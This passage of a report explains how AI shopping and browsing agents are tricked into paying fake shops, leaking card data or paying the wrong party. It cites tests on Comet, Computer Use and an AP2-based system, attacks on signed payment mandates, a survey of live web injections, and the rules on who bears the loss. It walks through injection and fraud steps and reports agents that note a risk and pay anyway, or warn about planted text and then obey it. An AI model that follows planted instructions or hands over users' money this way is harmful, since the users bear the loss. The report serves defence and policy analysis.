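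A message is more likely to succeed against any one person, because it arrives where the agent is likely to look. Someone who uses an agent for email will probably ask it for a summary eventually. The attacker can also tailor the message to the victim's accounts, such as a 1Password vault. An attacker could instead send the same message to many strangers, as with the invitations aimed at Gemini.

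The flaws in Claude for Chrome required less from the user, who did not have to ask the agent for anything. For ShadowPrompt, the user only had to visit a page. The forged click required a malicious extension and, in the default mode, one approval.

A user can reduce the risk from public pages by running the agent in a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to anything. Trail of Bits recommends a similar separation to developers but admits that it removes much of the convenience. A logged-out profile can't work for email, because the agent has to be logged in to read the mailbox. A user whose agent reads email can still prevent the agent from accessing the password manager, and can get login codes from a phone app, since codes sent by email offer little protection if the agent can read them.

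## How can an agent be made to hand over card details or pay the wrong party?

A thief who has a card's number, expiry date and security code can often start shopping at once. An agent that shops or pays bills can lose those details, or the money itself, in four ways, only some of which involve prompt injection.

| Route | What happens | Is it prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake shop | The agent enters the user's stored card on a fraudulent site | No. The site lies to the agent, as it would to a person |
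| Leaked card | Planted text makes the agent send card data it has seen to an outsider | Yes |
| Diverted payment | Planted text changes what the agent buys or whom it pays | Yes, although a false invoice can do the same without giving any orders |
| False request | The agent shows the user a convincing request for the card | Usually. Planted text misleads the agent, then ordinary phishing misleads the user |

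The distinction affects which defences can work. A filter for planted instructions won't flag a fake shop that simply offers a watch for sale, because the page contains no such instructions.

### A stored card on a fake shop

The best-known test of a fake shop is Guardio's *Scamlexity*, which the security company published on August 20, 2025, according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*. Guardio used Perplexity's Comet browser, and the successful version of the scam went like this:

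1. The researchers made a fake Walmart site with Lovable, a tool that builds websites from a written description. One prompt was enough.
2. The user opened the site in Comet, as someone might after clicking an advert or a link in a spam email. Google Safe Browsing, the browser's built-in warning system, did not block it.
3. The user told Comet to buy an Apple Watch.
4. Comet found the watch and put it in the cart, ignoring several signs that the shop was not Walmart.
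5. At the checkout, Comet filled in the address and card details from the browser's autofill data and placed the order without asking the user.

This was ordinary fraud against a machine. Comet did what its user had asked, but was wrong about who ran the shop.

Guardio says it ran the test "multiple times" but doesn't say how many, or how often each result occurred. In some runs Comet refused because the site looked suspicious, in others it asked the user to complete the checkout, and in others it paid. The test shows that Comet could give a card to a fake shop in August 2025, but not how likely it was to do so. Guardio makes scam-detection software, which gives it a reason to publicise failures, although it did report the runs in which Comet didn't pay.

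The same report includes a real case of prompt injection, which Guardio calls PromptFix. Hidden instructions beside a fake "prove you are human" box got Comet to click a button that downloaded a file. The file was harmless and no card was involved.

### What browser makers have changed

In November 2025, Perplexity made Comet ask for permission before it logs in to a site or completes a purchase, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, announced the change on November 14 in a post that LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* reproduces.

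OpenAI's Atlas browser lets users save cards for checkout autofill, but the agent cannot use autofill data, according to the help page that Willison quotes. The agent also pauses on financial sites to make sure the user is watching.

Google's auto browse agent in Chrome may ask the user to take over and finalise a payment. 9to5Google quotes Google as saying that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase. Opening a banking site triggers a firmer check, because Chrome compares the address with a fixed list of banks, but that list won't include a newly created fake shop. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission, and tells users that they are responsible for what it does.

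Blocking the agent's access to autofill seems the strongest of these measures for protecting a stored card, because it works even if the model fails to detect that the shop is fake. Asking the user to confirm before payment is weaker. A user who asked for an Apple Watch will probably approve buying one, so the pause helps only if they also check the shop's address, which they may not do.

Guardio's test came before Perplexity's change, so it doesn't show how Comet behaves now. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents and their safety measures, lists safety testing of Comet for prompt injection from web content, but such testing could miss a fake shop.

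### How often agents pay scam sites

A newer study, *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports how often agents were deceived, which Guardio left out, though it tested models rather than commercial browsers. The researchers rebuilt 363 scam websites from reports and archived copies, and connected six models to a browser with a short, neutral prompt. Each task began on the scam site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental or applying for a loan. The researchers counted the agent as deceived if it took the final step, whatever it told the user afterwards.

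The share of runs in which the agent was deceived ranged from 11 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The average was 31 percent for shops that take the money and send nothing, the category closest to the fake Walmart.

The agents went ahead in 28 percent of scams that involved a payment, but in only 2 percent of those that involved handing over login credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When the recipient of the payment was a private individual, they paid in 22 percent of runs.

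Guardio's test is a reason for caution about taking the 2 percent figure to mean that a card number is fairly safe. In several of the payments that Wu and colleagues quote, the money came from a balance already held on the site, so the agent had no card number to type. At a normal checkout with autofill, paying also discloses the card, so an agent could treat the checkout as a routine payment and give the shop all the card's details.

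In 220 of the 492 deceived runs, the agent mentioned a specific risk but went ahead. One agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private owner, which the site said would not count towards the rent, and then sent it. When deceived agents voiced a concern and explained why they continued, they usually cited the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it.

When the researchers asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam, the models recognised 97 percent of the scams, including 95 percent of those that had deceived them. Adding a sentence to the user's request to warn that some websites may be scams cut deception by 24 percentage points in the three models tested this way, but it also reduced their completion of legitimate tasks by 3 points. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

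These rates may not match those on the open web. The researchers made sure that each site showed a warning sign before the final step, adding one to about half of them. Real scams often give no such sign until the goods fail to arrive, so agents might do worse against them. But most of the six models were their makers' smaller ones, and stronger models might do better. The researchers did not compare the agents with people.

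### Card data that leaves with the agent

To steal card details through an agent, the attacker needs them to be in the agent's context already. The user may have typed them into the chat, or the agent may have read them on a page. The agent then reads a planted request for the details and writes them into a form, comment or email that the attacker can see.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, gave Anthropic's Computer Use agent a full card number and an address in its instructions, then sent it to look for a fictitious refrigerator. A Reddit post contained instructions to continue on another website, where a form required a card number in exchange for product details. The agent gave up the private information in all 10 trials.

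When the researchers gave the agent the malicious address directly, it refused to hand over the data in all 10 trials. They conclude that the agent trusted the link because it came from Reddit. That is plausible, but the post also contained a command, so it's hard to separate the effect of Reddit's reputation from that of the command. The simplest posts, with no pictures and little justification, worked best.

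Ten trials are few, although a difference between 10 and 0 is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment's age is a bigger limitation, because it dates from early 2025 and the agents people use now have different models and more safeguards.

### The banking-agent experiment

In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of data an agent leaks. They built a fictitious banking assistant in AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, and gave it 16 tasks, including paying a bill and updating an address. While the agent worked, one of its tools returned a planted message, written as if from the user, that asked the agent to email personal data to an outside address.

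The researchers tried four versions of the message with each task, which made 64 cases for each of six models. The attacks succeeded about 20 percent of the time against most models, 40 percent against Llama 4 and 7.8 percent against GPT-4o.

The data that the message asked for made a large difference:

- A request for the account balance and home address worked in 93 percent of cases with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55 percent with Llama 4.
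- A request for only the password failed every time with every model except Llama 4.
- A request for the password and one other item often got the other item. Only GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 also gave up the password, in 3 and 2 of the 16 tasks.
- With two other items in the request, most of the models gave up the password at least once.

The models seem to have learned to withhold data labelled as a password better than they learned to reject instructions from a stranger. An agent that emails someone's balance and address to a criminal has followed the injected instruction, even if it refuses to include the password.

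In a later part of the study, the researchers included the card number and security code in a list of highly sensitive data, along with passwords, passport numbers and phone numbers. Three of the four versions of the message asked for one item from this list, chosen at random, and the fourth asked only for less sensitive data. The models withheld the listed items more often than less sensitive ones, such as a date of birth or an account balance, but were more likely to reveal them when a message asked for both kinds together. The study reports results for the list as a whole, so they don't show whether a model guards a card number as closely as a password or only as closely as a phone number.

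With 32 more tasks, attacks succeeded about 15 percent of the time on average. Tasks that looked up account information were the most vulnerable, perhaps because the attacker's request resembled the user's. Requests to move money were less vulnerable. In a separate comparison, knowing both the user's name and the model's raised the attacker's success rate from 12.7 to 16.8 percent. The defences that Alizadeh and colleagues tried blocked many attacks, but none stopped every leak in the larger set of tasks. The detector that scanned for injections also made the agent much worse at its job.

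All of the models are now old. The study is more useful for its comparison between kinds of data than for its rates.

### What 2026 tests add about card data

The browser tests by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, included shopping and banking pages. Atlas copied the requested information to another site in 12 of 15 runs after visiting a shop account, and in 9 of 15 after visiting a bank account.

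Those results are worse than the 2 percent in ScamWorld, but the two tests measured different things, since the browser test used planted instructions and ScamWorld mostly relied on deception. The information leaked in the browser test could also be an address or an order instead of card details, and the pages hid most of the digits in card numbers. So the test shows that current browser agents can leak financial information, but not that they leak whole card numbers.

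*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping system built on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases by agents. The system used separate agents to shop, act for the merchant, process payments and look after users' credentials, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one direct injection attack, a malicious customer typed requests meant to make the system reveal other customers' stored credentials. According to the paper, such a leak can happen even when the system correctly checks every signed authorisation for a purchase, because the attacker isn't trying to buy anything.

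The evidence is therefore weakest for full card numbers. The clearest demonstration is from early 2025, and the newer tests use masked numbers, mix cards with other secrets or measure payments instead. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which aims to measure fraud detection for agents that spend money, acknowledges that defenders currently cannot measure payment attacks by automated agents working at machine speed.

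### Changing the purchase or the payee

An attacker doesn't need the card number if the agent will spend the money for them. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill:

1. The agent opens the bill, which a criminal has altered or replaced.
2. Planted text in the bill tells the agent to send the payment to a different account.
3. The agent prepares a transfer with the new account number. It has permission to make payments, so the bank accepts the request.
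4. The agent tells the user that it has paid the bill.

The criminal could leave out the instruction to the agent and just print the wrong account number on the bill. That would be fraud rather than injection, and people fall for it too. A filter for injected instructions might catch the instruction but would probably miss the false number. Checking the account number against last month's payment could catch both attacks.

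The banking tasks in AgentDojo show how easily an agent could be made to pay the wrong party. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a text file, and in another, to adjust the rent according to a landlord's notice. Both tasks require the agent to act on information from a document, so it can't just ignore everything in the document about payments. But Alizadeh and colleagues used these tasks to measure leaked data, not diverted money, and their lower success rate for transfers is weak evidence of how often an agent would pay the wrong account.

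Changing what the agent buys can be subtler. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a provider gave orders to the user's assistant. A dishonest seller could do the same to sell an overpriced product. The user would receive a real product and a correct receipt, and might never notice that anything had gone wrong.

An attacker who diverts a transfer also needs a bank account to receive it, and one who diverts a purchase needs a shop or a delivery address. Investigators may be able to trace any of these to a person. Criminals have ways around this, but an attacker who steals a card number doesn't need an account, shop or address at the time of the theft.

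### A request for the card that the user believes

If the agent has no card, an attacker can use it to ask the user for one. Sadek (2025), in *Perplexing*, describes how researchers at Alice, an AI security company, did this with the free version of Comet:

1. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a shared Google document.
2. The user asks Comet to summarise it.
3. Comet displays a message saying that the user needs to upgrade, with a link.
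4. The link leads to an imitation of Perplexity's upgrade page.
5. The user enters a card number, which goes to the attacker.

The researchers got the idea when they hit a real usage limit during testing and Comet told them to upgrade. A free user might well have seen that message before. The fake one appears in the assistant's own panel, where the user has no obvious reason to suspect that a stranger wrote it.

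The attack used prompt injection to make Comet show the link, then relied on phishing to get the card details. The researchers did not test how many people would enter them. In many attempts, Comet detected the hidden instructions and refused to summarise the page. The attack did not work on the paid version, possibly because it used stronger models.

Alice reported the problem on September 16, 2025, and Perplexity marked the report "non-applicable" nine days later. After Alice published its findings on October 6, Perplexity reclassified the problem and raised its severity. Alice took the post down for four days to give Perplexity time to fix it.

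An attacker can also get an agent to lead a user into handing over details without prompt injection. In another of Guardio's tests, Comet read a fake Wells Fargo email, opened its link to a real phishing page, invited the user to log in and helped fill in the form. The page asked for bank credentials rather than card details, but the user faced a similar risk because Comet seemed to vouch for the site.

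### Where the agent gets the card, and what a thief can do with it

The danger depends on where the card details are and whether the agent can read them or only spend with them.

| Where the card is | What the agent can reach | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Browser autofill | The whole card, if the browser lets the agent fill in forms with it | A fake shop |
| The chat | The full number, for as long as it stays in the context or memory | A leak |
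| A saved wallet or shop account | Usually a masked number and the ability to pay | The wrong purchase or payee |
| Past emails and documents | Mostly masked numbers on receipts, but a full number if somebody once sent it | A leak |
| The user's own purse | Nothing | A false request |

Typing a card number into the chat is probably the riskiest choice, because it gives the model the number itself. Li and colleagues warn that an agent's long-term memory can retain card details well after the purchase, and that users may have no way to see what is in it. Email is another source of information that users can easily overlook. Google says its Chrome agent may use information from connected apps such as Google Workspace and share it with the sites it visits.

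A card number alone is of limited use to a thief, because most online shops also ask for the expiry date and security code, and the bank may ask the cardholder to approve the payment. Some merchants check less, however, and a thief can quote the number in a phone call to pass as the cardholder's bank. A fake checkout is more dangerous because it collects the card number, expiry date, security code, name and billing address together, which is all that many shops require.

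If an injected instruction makes an agent buy a $200 gift card, the attacker gets $200 and has to deceive the agent again to get more. An attacker who gets a full set of card details no longer needs the agent. They can shop elsewhere until the card reaches its limit or the bank cancels it, and a confirmation step in the user's browser won't apply to those purchases. A fake shop can take both the payment and the card details, so even an owner who gets a refund should ask the bank to replace the card.

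A single approval can sometimes lead to repeated charges even if nobody steals the card number. In ScamWorld, agents fell for 26 percent of subscription traps, in which a small or free purchase signs the user up for regular payments. A payment token, which replaces the card number and works only under set conditions, can limit the loss if it covers just one payment of a fixed amount.

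## What limits the loss when a shopping agent is deceived?

If a criminal deceives a shopping agent, the payment system can limit the loss. The agent can carry something less valuable than a card number, the user can cap the amount, and the bank can check with the cardholder before any money moves. These protections don't depend on the model detecting the deception, but each works against only some thefts.

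### Four protections on one purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The user's ordinary card has a much higher limit, so these protections could help:

- **Payment token.** In this case, the token that replaces the card number works only at one named shop and for up to $50. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes schemes from several card networks in which the agent gets a single-purpose token and the consumer sets its limits.
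- **Single-use card.** This is a card number that stops working after one payment. Any shop that takes cards can usually accept it.
- **Spending cap.** A reliable way to set one is to give the agent a separate wallet that holds only the money it may spend.
- **The bank's check on the buyer.** UK and EU rules call this strong customer authentication. The buyer has to provide at least two kinds of proof from three: something they know, such as a PIN, something they have, such as a phone, and a physical feature, such as a fingerprint.

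The table shows what each would do about the four kinds of theft.

| Protection | Fake shop | Leaked card details | Diverted payment | False request for the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token for one shop, up to $50 | Stops it if the user named the real shop | Makes the details useless elsewhere | Stops a new payee, but not a worse camera from the same shop | No effect |
| Single-use card | Allows one charge and no more | Makes the details useless after the first payment | No effect on that payment | No effect |
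| Wallet holding $50 | Limits the loss to $50 | Limits the loss to $50 | Limits the loss to $50 | No effect |
| Bank asks the cardholder | Little effect, because the user expects to pay for a camera | Stops purchases that trigger the check | Stops it if the user notices a wrong name or amount | May stop the thief's later purchases |

How well a token protects against a fake shop depends on who chooses the shop. If the agent finds a fake shop and then requests a token for it, the token will name that shop and the payment will go through. The shop still gets no more than $50, and it can't use the token anywhere else.

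A false request for payment is the hardest to deal with, because the user enters their ordinary card details and the limits on the agent's money don't apply to that card. Only the bank's check covers it, and a user who thinks they are paying for an upgrade may approve the charge.

Agents also make the bank's check harder to use. An agent has no fingerprint and shouldn't have the user's PIN, so Freshfields suggests giving it a time-limited token showing that the user passed the check earlier. This is convenient but removes the moment when the user might have noticed the wrong payee. Freshfields adds that no current rules explicitly deal with authentication by non-humans.

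Banks also check for many payment requests in quick succession, which can be a sign that someone has taken over an account. An agent can legitimately make that many requests within seconds. If banks relax this check for agents, they may miss some payments by deceived agents.

### What the user signs in Google's protocol

Tokens and caps limit a payment but don't prove what the user agreed to buy. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide that proof. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported its launch in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, and work on the protocol has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops secure sign-in standards.

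The protocol relies on mandates, which are records with a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and any later change to the record makes it invalid. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and a Payment Mandate covers how they pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, sets out how this works when the user is present:

1. The agent finds a camera and asks the shop for a checkout. The shop returns a signed record of the items and the price.
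2. The agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface". This is a screen that ordinary software controls, with no language model involved.
3. The user reads the details on that screen and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. This produces the signed mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that looks after the user's card. The provider checks the mandate and returns a payment token.
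5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and then requests payment.
6. The shop and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the shop's signed checkout. If someone tried to use the Payment Mandate for a different basket, the hashes wouldn't match. The shopping agent also can't leak the card number, because it never needs it.

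A user can also let the agent finish a purchase alone by signing "open" mandates in advance. These contain conditions instead of a final basket. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists conditions for the permitted shops, the items, the price range, the total budget and how often the agent may pay. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key. The shop and the payment companies must check these mandates against the user's conditions and refuse the purchase if they don't recognise a condition.

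These conditions limit the loss only if somebody includes them and sets them correctly. The documentation defines the price range in whole cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who confused cents with dollars could set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user approved, what the shop offered and what each company accepted. A fake shop can sign a checkout too, so these records aren't evidence that the shop is honest. The specification leaves out how to use the evidence to decide who pays.

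### What "Whispers of Wealth" tested

The signatures protect a purchase once the user has signed. In January 2026, *Whispers of Wealth* tested what an attacker could do before then. The researchers asked their Gemini-based shopping system to find basketball shoes for outdoor use, 10 times with ordinary product descriptions and 10 times after adding hidden instructions to one description. They also tried the direct attack on other customers' data 10 times.

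| Condition | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 10 | The system never put an irrelevant product first |
| Instructions in a description | 10 | The chosen product came first every time |
| Direct requests for another user's data | 10 | The system revealed the data twice |

In 6 of the 10 trials with hidden instructions, the ranking clearly conflicted with something the user had asked for, such as a brand. In the other 4, the product partly matched the request, so the effect of the instructions is harder to judge.

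The researchers measured the ranking, not completed purchases. Their system followed the version of the protocol in which the user approves the final basket, so a user who wanted another brand could still have refused. The top position is valuable anyway because many people will accept the first reasonable suggestion.

In one of the two leaks, the system accepted a claim to be a different user and fetched that user's data without checking again. It partly attempted this in three more trials. Because there were only 10 attempts, the true leak rate could be between about 3 and 56 percent.

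The leak seems to be more a fault of this system than of the protocol. The researchers built the system themselves on the earlier version, with invented customers. Version 0.2 requires ordinary code, not a language model, to carry out each party's checks, including who may use a stored card, so a system that followed it shouldn't let a model decide whose data to fetch. The rule wouldn't prevent the change in ranking, because choosing products is the model's job.

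### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 and catalogued 48 threats, eight of which they rated as high risk. No complete public system was available, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks on it. One of these involves a camera with a $50 limit, bought by an agent while the user is away:

1. The agent has a component that compares each proposed mandate with the user's request. An update to its prompt has made it more lenient, so it now accepts differences that seem to have a good reason.
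2. A dishonest shop's terms claim that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The shop's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent copies the range into the open mandate and leaves out any restriction on the payee.
4. The lenient component raises no warning. The trusted surface shows the user a camera expected to cost $50, with the extra $30 described as headroom. The user signs.
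5. The shop charges $80 for the same camera. The agent signs the final mandates, which meet all the user's conditions.

Every check passed, and nobody forged a signature or changed a record. The signatures prove that the user approved a limit of $80, but not that the user wanted to pay $80 for a $50 camera.

This attack works only if the shop controls both its terms and a pricing tool, the agent's developer has weakened a check, and the user accepts an explanation for a higher limit. Even then, the extra loss is only $30. The missing payee is more worrying, since the signed mandate would allow a payment within that range to anyone.

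Aviv and colleagues suggest that the trusted surface should reject any maximum above the user's stated limit and flag an unrestricted payee. This could work well because it runs on ordinary software, which doesn't treat injected text as instructions. But the software would need a reliable record of the $50 limit, and if it got the limit from the agent, the attacker might be able to change that too.

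AP2's designers don't appear to have replied publicly to either paper. Their documentation does address agents' mistakes, under the principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". They argue that a payment should rest on proof of what the user wanted, because a model's interpretation is too uncertain. When the user will be away, the agent must therefore repeat back its interpretation of the purchase request, and the user must approve it.

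That works well against an agent that misunderstands a request or exceeds a limit, but less well against the camera attack, because the user approved the mandate. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, which is the part that injected text affects.

### The schemes of Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI

In April 2025, Visa announced Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard announced Agent Pay. Both replace the card number with a token for the agent and let the cardholder set limits. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a shopper buy through ChatGPT. Stripe's token for these purchases works only with a particular seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

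Mastercard also supported AP2, so the schemes are only partly rivals. The tokens mainly limit where and how much an agent can spend, while AP2 adds a signed record of what the user approved.

Freshfields reports that some payment platforms admit only registered agents. Registration helps a shop tell a known shopping agent from a criminal's program, but it doesn't help if the known agent is following a criminal's instructions, because the payment still comes from the software the shop expects.

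### Who bears the loss in the United States

Consumer protection rules can also limit a customer's loss. In the United States, Regulation Z limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers. Someone who reports a lost debit card within two business days of discovering the loss can lose at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500, and a customer who waits more than 60 days after receiving a statement may have to pay for all later losses.

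These limits should apply when a thief gets card details from an agent and uses them to buy things, because the thief never had permission to use the card. It doesn't matter much that the details came from an agent.

Liability is less clear when the user's own agent makes the payment. Under Regulation E, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A bank could argue that the same applies to someone who gives an agent access to an account. The customer could reply that software isn't a "person" under the regulation, and that the criminal who planted the instructions really started the transfer.

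PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that existing US law doesn't allow anyone to hold an agent legally responsible. When a shopping agent is deceived, the loss therefore has to fall on the customer, the bank, the shop or the agent's developer.

A bank may also lack the information to decide. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. AP2's mandates could help show the bank what was authorised, although in the camera attack they would support the shop's case.

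If a shopping agent pays a fake shop by credit card and the goods never arrive, Regulation Z lets the cardholder dispute the charge. This is one reason to give the agent a credit card rather than access to a bank account.

Banks have begun to address these losses in their terms. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents use their accounts. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had warned customers in October about "rogue agents" and the risk of a "liability transfer".

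### The United Kingdom and the European Union

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, gives the example of a very small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A criminal uses hidden text in an invoice to divert a payment to a new account. The owner hasn't clicked on anything or approved that payment.

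UK rules offer two ways to get the money back. The first covers unauthorised payments, which the bank must refund promptly. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, but one consent given in advance can cover several payments. The bank can therefore argue that the owner consented when they set up the agent. The owner can reply that they agreed to pay real invoices, not to pay any account whose details a stranger put in one.

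The second route covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims, including consumers, charities and very small businesses. Freshfields explains that the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000. But the rules define the fraud as deceiving "a consumer", and a criminal who tricks a shopping agent has deceived software. RUSI concludes that such a payment may fall outside both routes, because it may count as authorised under the first and the second may require that a human was deceived.

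It would be odd if neither route covered the loss, because the second probably would have if the criminal had fooled the owner directly with the same invoice. A business that delegates a payment to an agent shouldn't have less protection than one that makes the same mistake by hand, unless it ignored clear warnings about the agent. But this is an argument about what the rules should say, and a bank doesn't have to accept it.

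The wording of the owner's permission could greatly affect the loss. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider authority to choose whom to pay. Under the narrower permission, a payment to a criminal would be outside what the business agreed to, so the business would have a better claim. Its software could also block the payment.

The UK regulations implement the EU's second Payment Services Directive, so the same dispute about consent can arise in the EU. The directive also requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, but it has no equivalent of the UK's scheme for reimbursing people tricked by a criminal into making a transfer. Victims in the EU therefore depend more on showing that the payment was unauthorised.

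### What British regulators said in 2026

In March, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, said it would consider whether payments by agents require new or different regulation, as Payment Expert (2026) reported. By October, it was planning a framework to cover agents' identity, the authority users delegate to them, and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

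The FCA published its expectations for firms on November 24 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents and what liabilities this could create. A firm remains responsible for following the rules even if another company supplied its AI system.

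This calls for banks to prepare for the problem but doesn't specify who must bear the loss. A bank could avoid the risk by refusing payments from agents. If it accepts them, it will need a record of what the customer allowed.

Customers should also keep a record of their conversation with the agent, because AP2's evidence includes only the mandates and receipts. If a customer asks for a camera for no more than $50 and later disputes an $80 charge, that conversation might be the only proof of the $50 limit.

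## Which of these attacks have been seen outside the laboratory?

Researchers, not criminals, opened the windows in Tel Aviv, took over the 1Password account and overcharged for the $50 camera. Their work shows what is possible, but not whether anyone has used these attacks to harm somebody. The evidence comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

- **Demonstration.** A researcher makes the attack work on a test account or a test system.
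- **Live text.** Somebody finds hostile instructions on a real page, although perhaps no agent has ever obeyed them.
- **Attempt.** Hostile instructions reach an agent that people use for real work, whether or not it follows them.
- **Loss.** The agent follows the instructions and somebody loses money, data or control of a device.

There are many demonstrations. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists ten products and tools that Rehberger's published research covered in the first half of August 2025 alone, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. There is much less evidence in the other three grades.

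### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the internet for prompt injections. Their main source was about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, including some that no web page links to.

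The search produced 31,206 matches. About half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That left 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The researchers automatically counted the 7,887 matches in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page, as injections because such phrases have no ordinary purpose there. They sorted the rest partly by hand, labelling similar matches as a group.

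Only the Common Crawl results show how widespread the practice is, because the researchers searched the other two services specifically for suspicious phrases. In Common Crawl, they found injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million.

Most of these texts are copies, and 54 templates account for 95 percent of the injections. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another, which tells the model to repeat a fixed text forever, appears on half of the hosts. The number of websites is therefore a poor guide to the number of people involved.

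| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of all 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop the reuse of content or personal details | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Obtain private data | 13 | 0.1% |

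The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one injection can have several purposes.

Much of this looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies whose programs collect their pages. Website owners had added 81 percent of the injections in Common Crawl to their own sites. Under 2 percent came from visitors' comments and similar contributions, which a stranger could use to reach other people's agents.

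Of the 13 injections meant to extract data, nine targeted the AI system's own instructions and four targeted secrets. The researchers have no category for payments and did not identify home assistants among the kinds of agent targeted.

The injections tend to stay in place for a long time. About two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection in that copy. About 87 percent of the injections are invisible to human visitors.

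### How often models followed the text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent.

| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
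| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text followed the injection most often, in 8 percent of runs. The other groups followed it in 2.4 to 3.4 percent of plain-text runs. The researchers think the other three formats help the model because they keep signs that someone has hidden the text, such as a comment marker or a style that makes it invisible.

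Many runs failed because the page was too long for the model, so they are not evidence of resistance. They don't explain the difference between formats, however, since leaving them out raises the HTML rate only from 1.1 to 1.4 percent. In six runs, the model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

Summarising a page is a milder test of resistance to prompt injection than acting on the page, because a model writing a summary has no reason to follow any instruction it finds there. An agent that installs software or fills in a form has to follow some of the page's instructions, so a planted one is harder to tell from the rest. The agent may also read the planted instruction at one step and act on it several steps later, after the user has stopped watching.

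The consequences differ too, since a bad payment can lose money rather than just waste a minute, as a bad summary does. But a real agent may have filters and confirmations that the test left out. Khodayari and colleagues say that other tasks could be either more or less vulnerable.

### What a keyword search misses

A search for known phrases can miss reworded or encoded instructions and those in most other languages, and this search did not examine images. A website can also send the injection only to visitors that look like AI agents, in which case an archive's crawler gets a page without it.

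The larger gap is that Common Crawl doesn't contain people's email, calendars or phone notifications, which attacks used to reach Gemini and the 1Password vault. The count is therefore a minimum for the open web and doesn't cover attacks through those private channels.

### What Google and the security companies found

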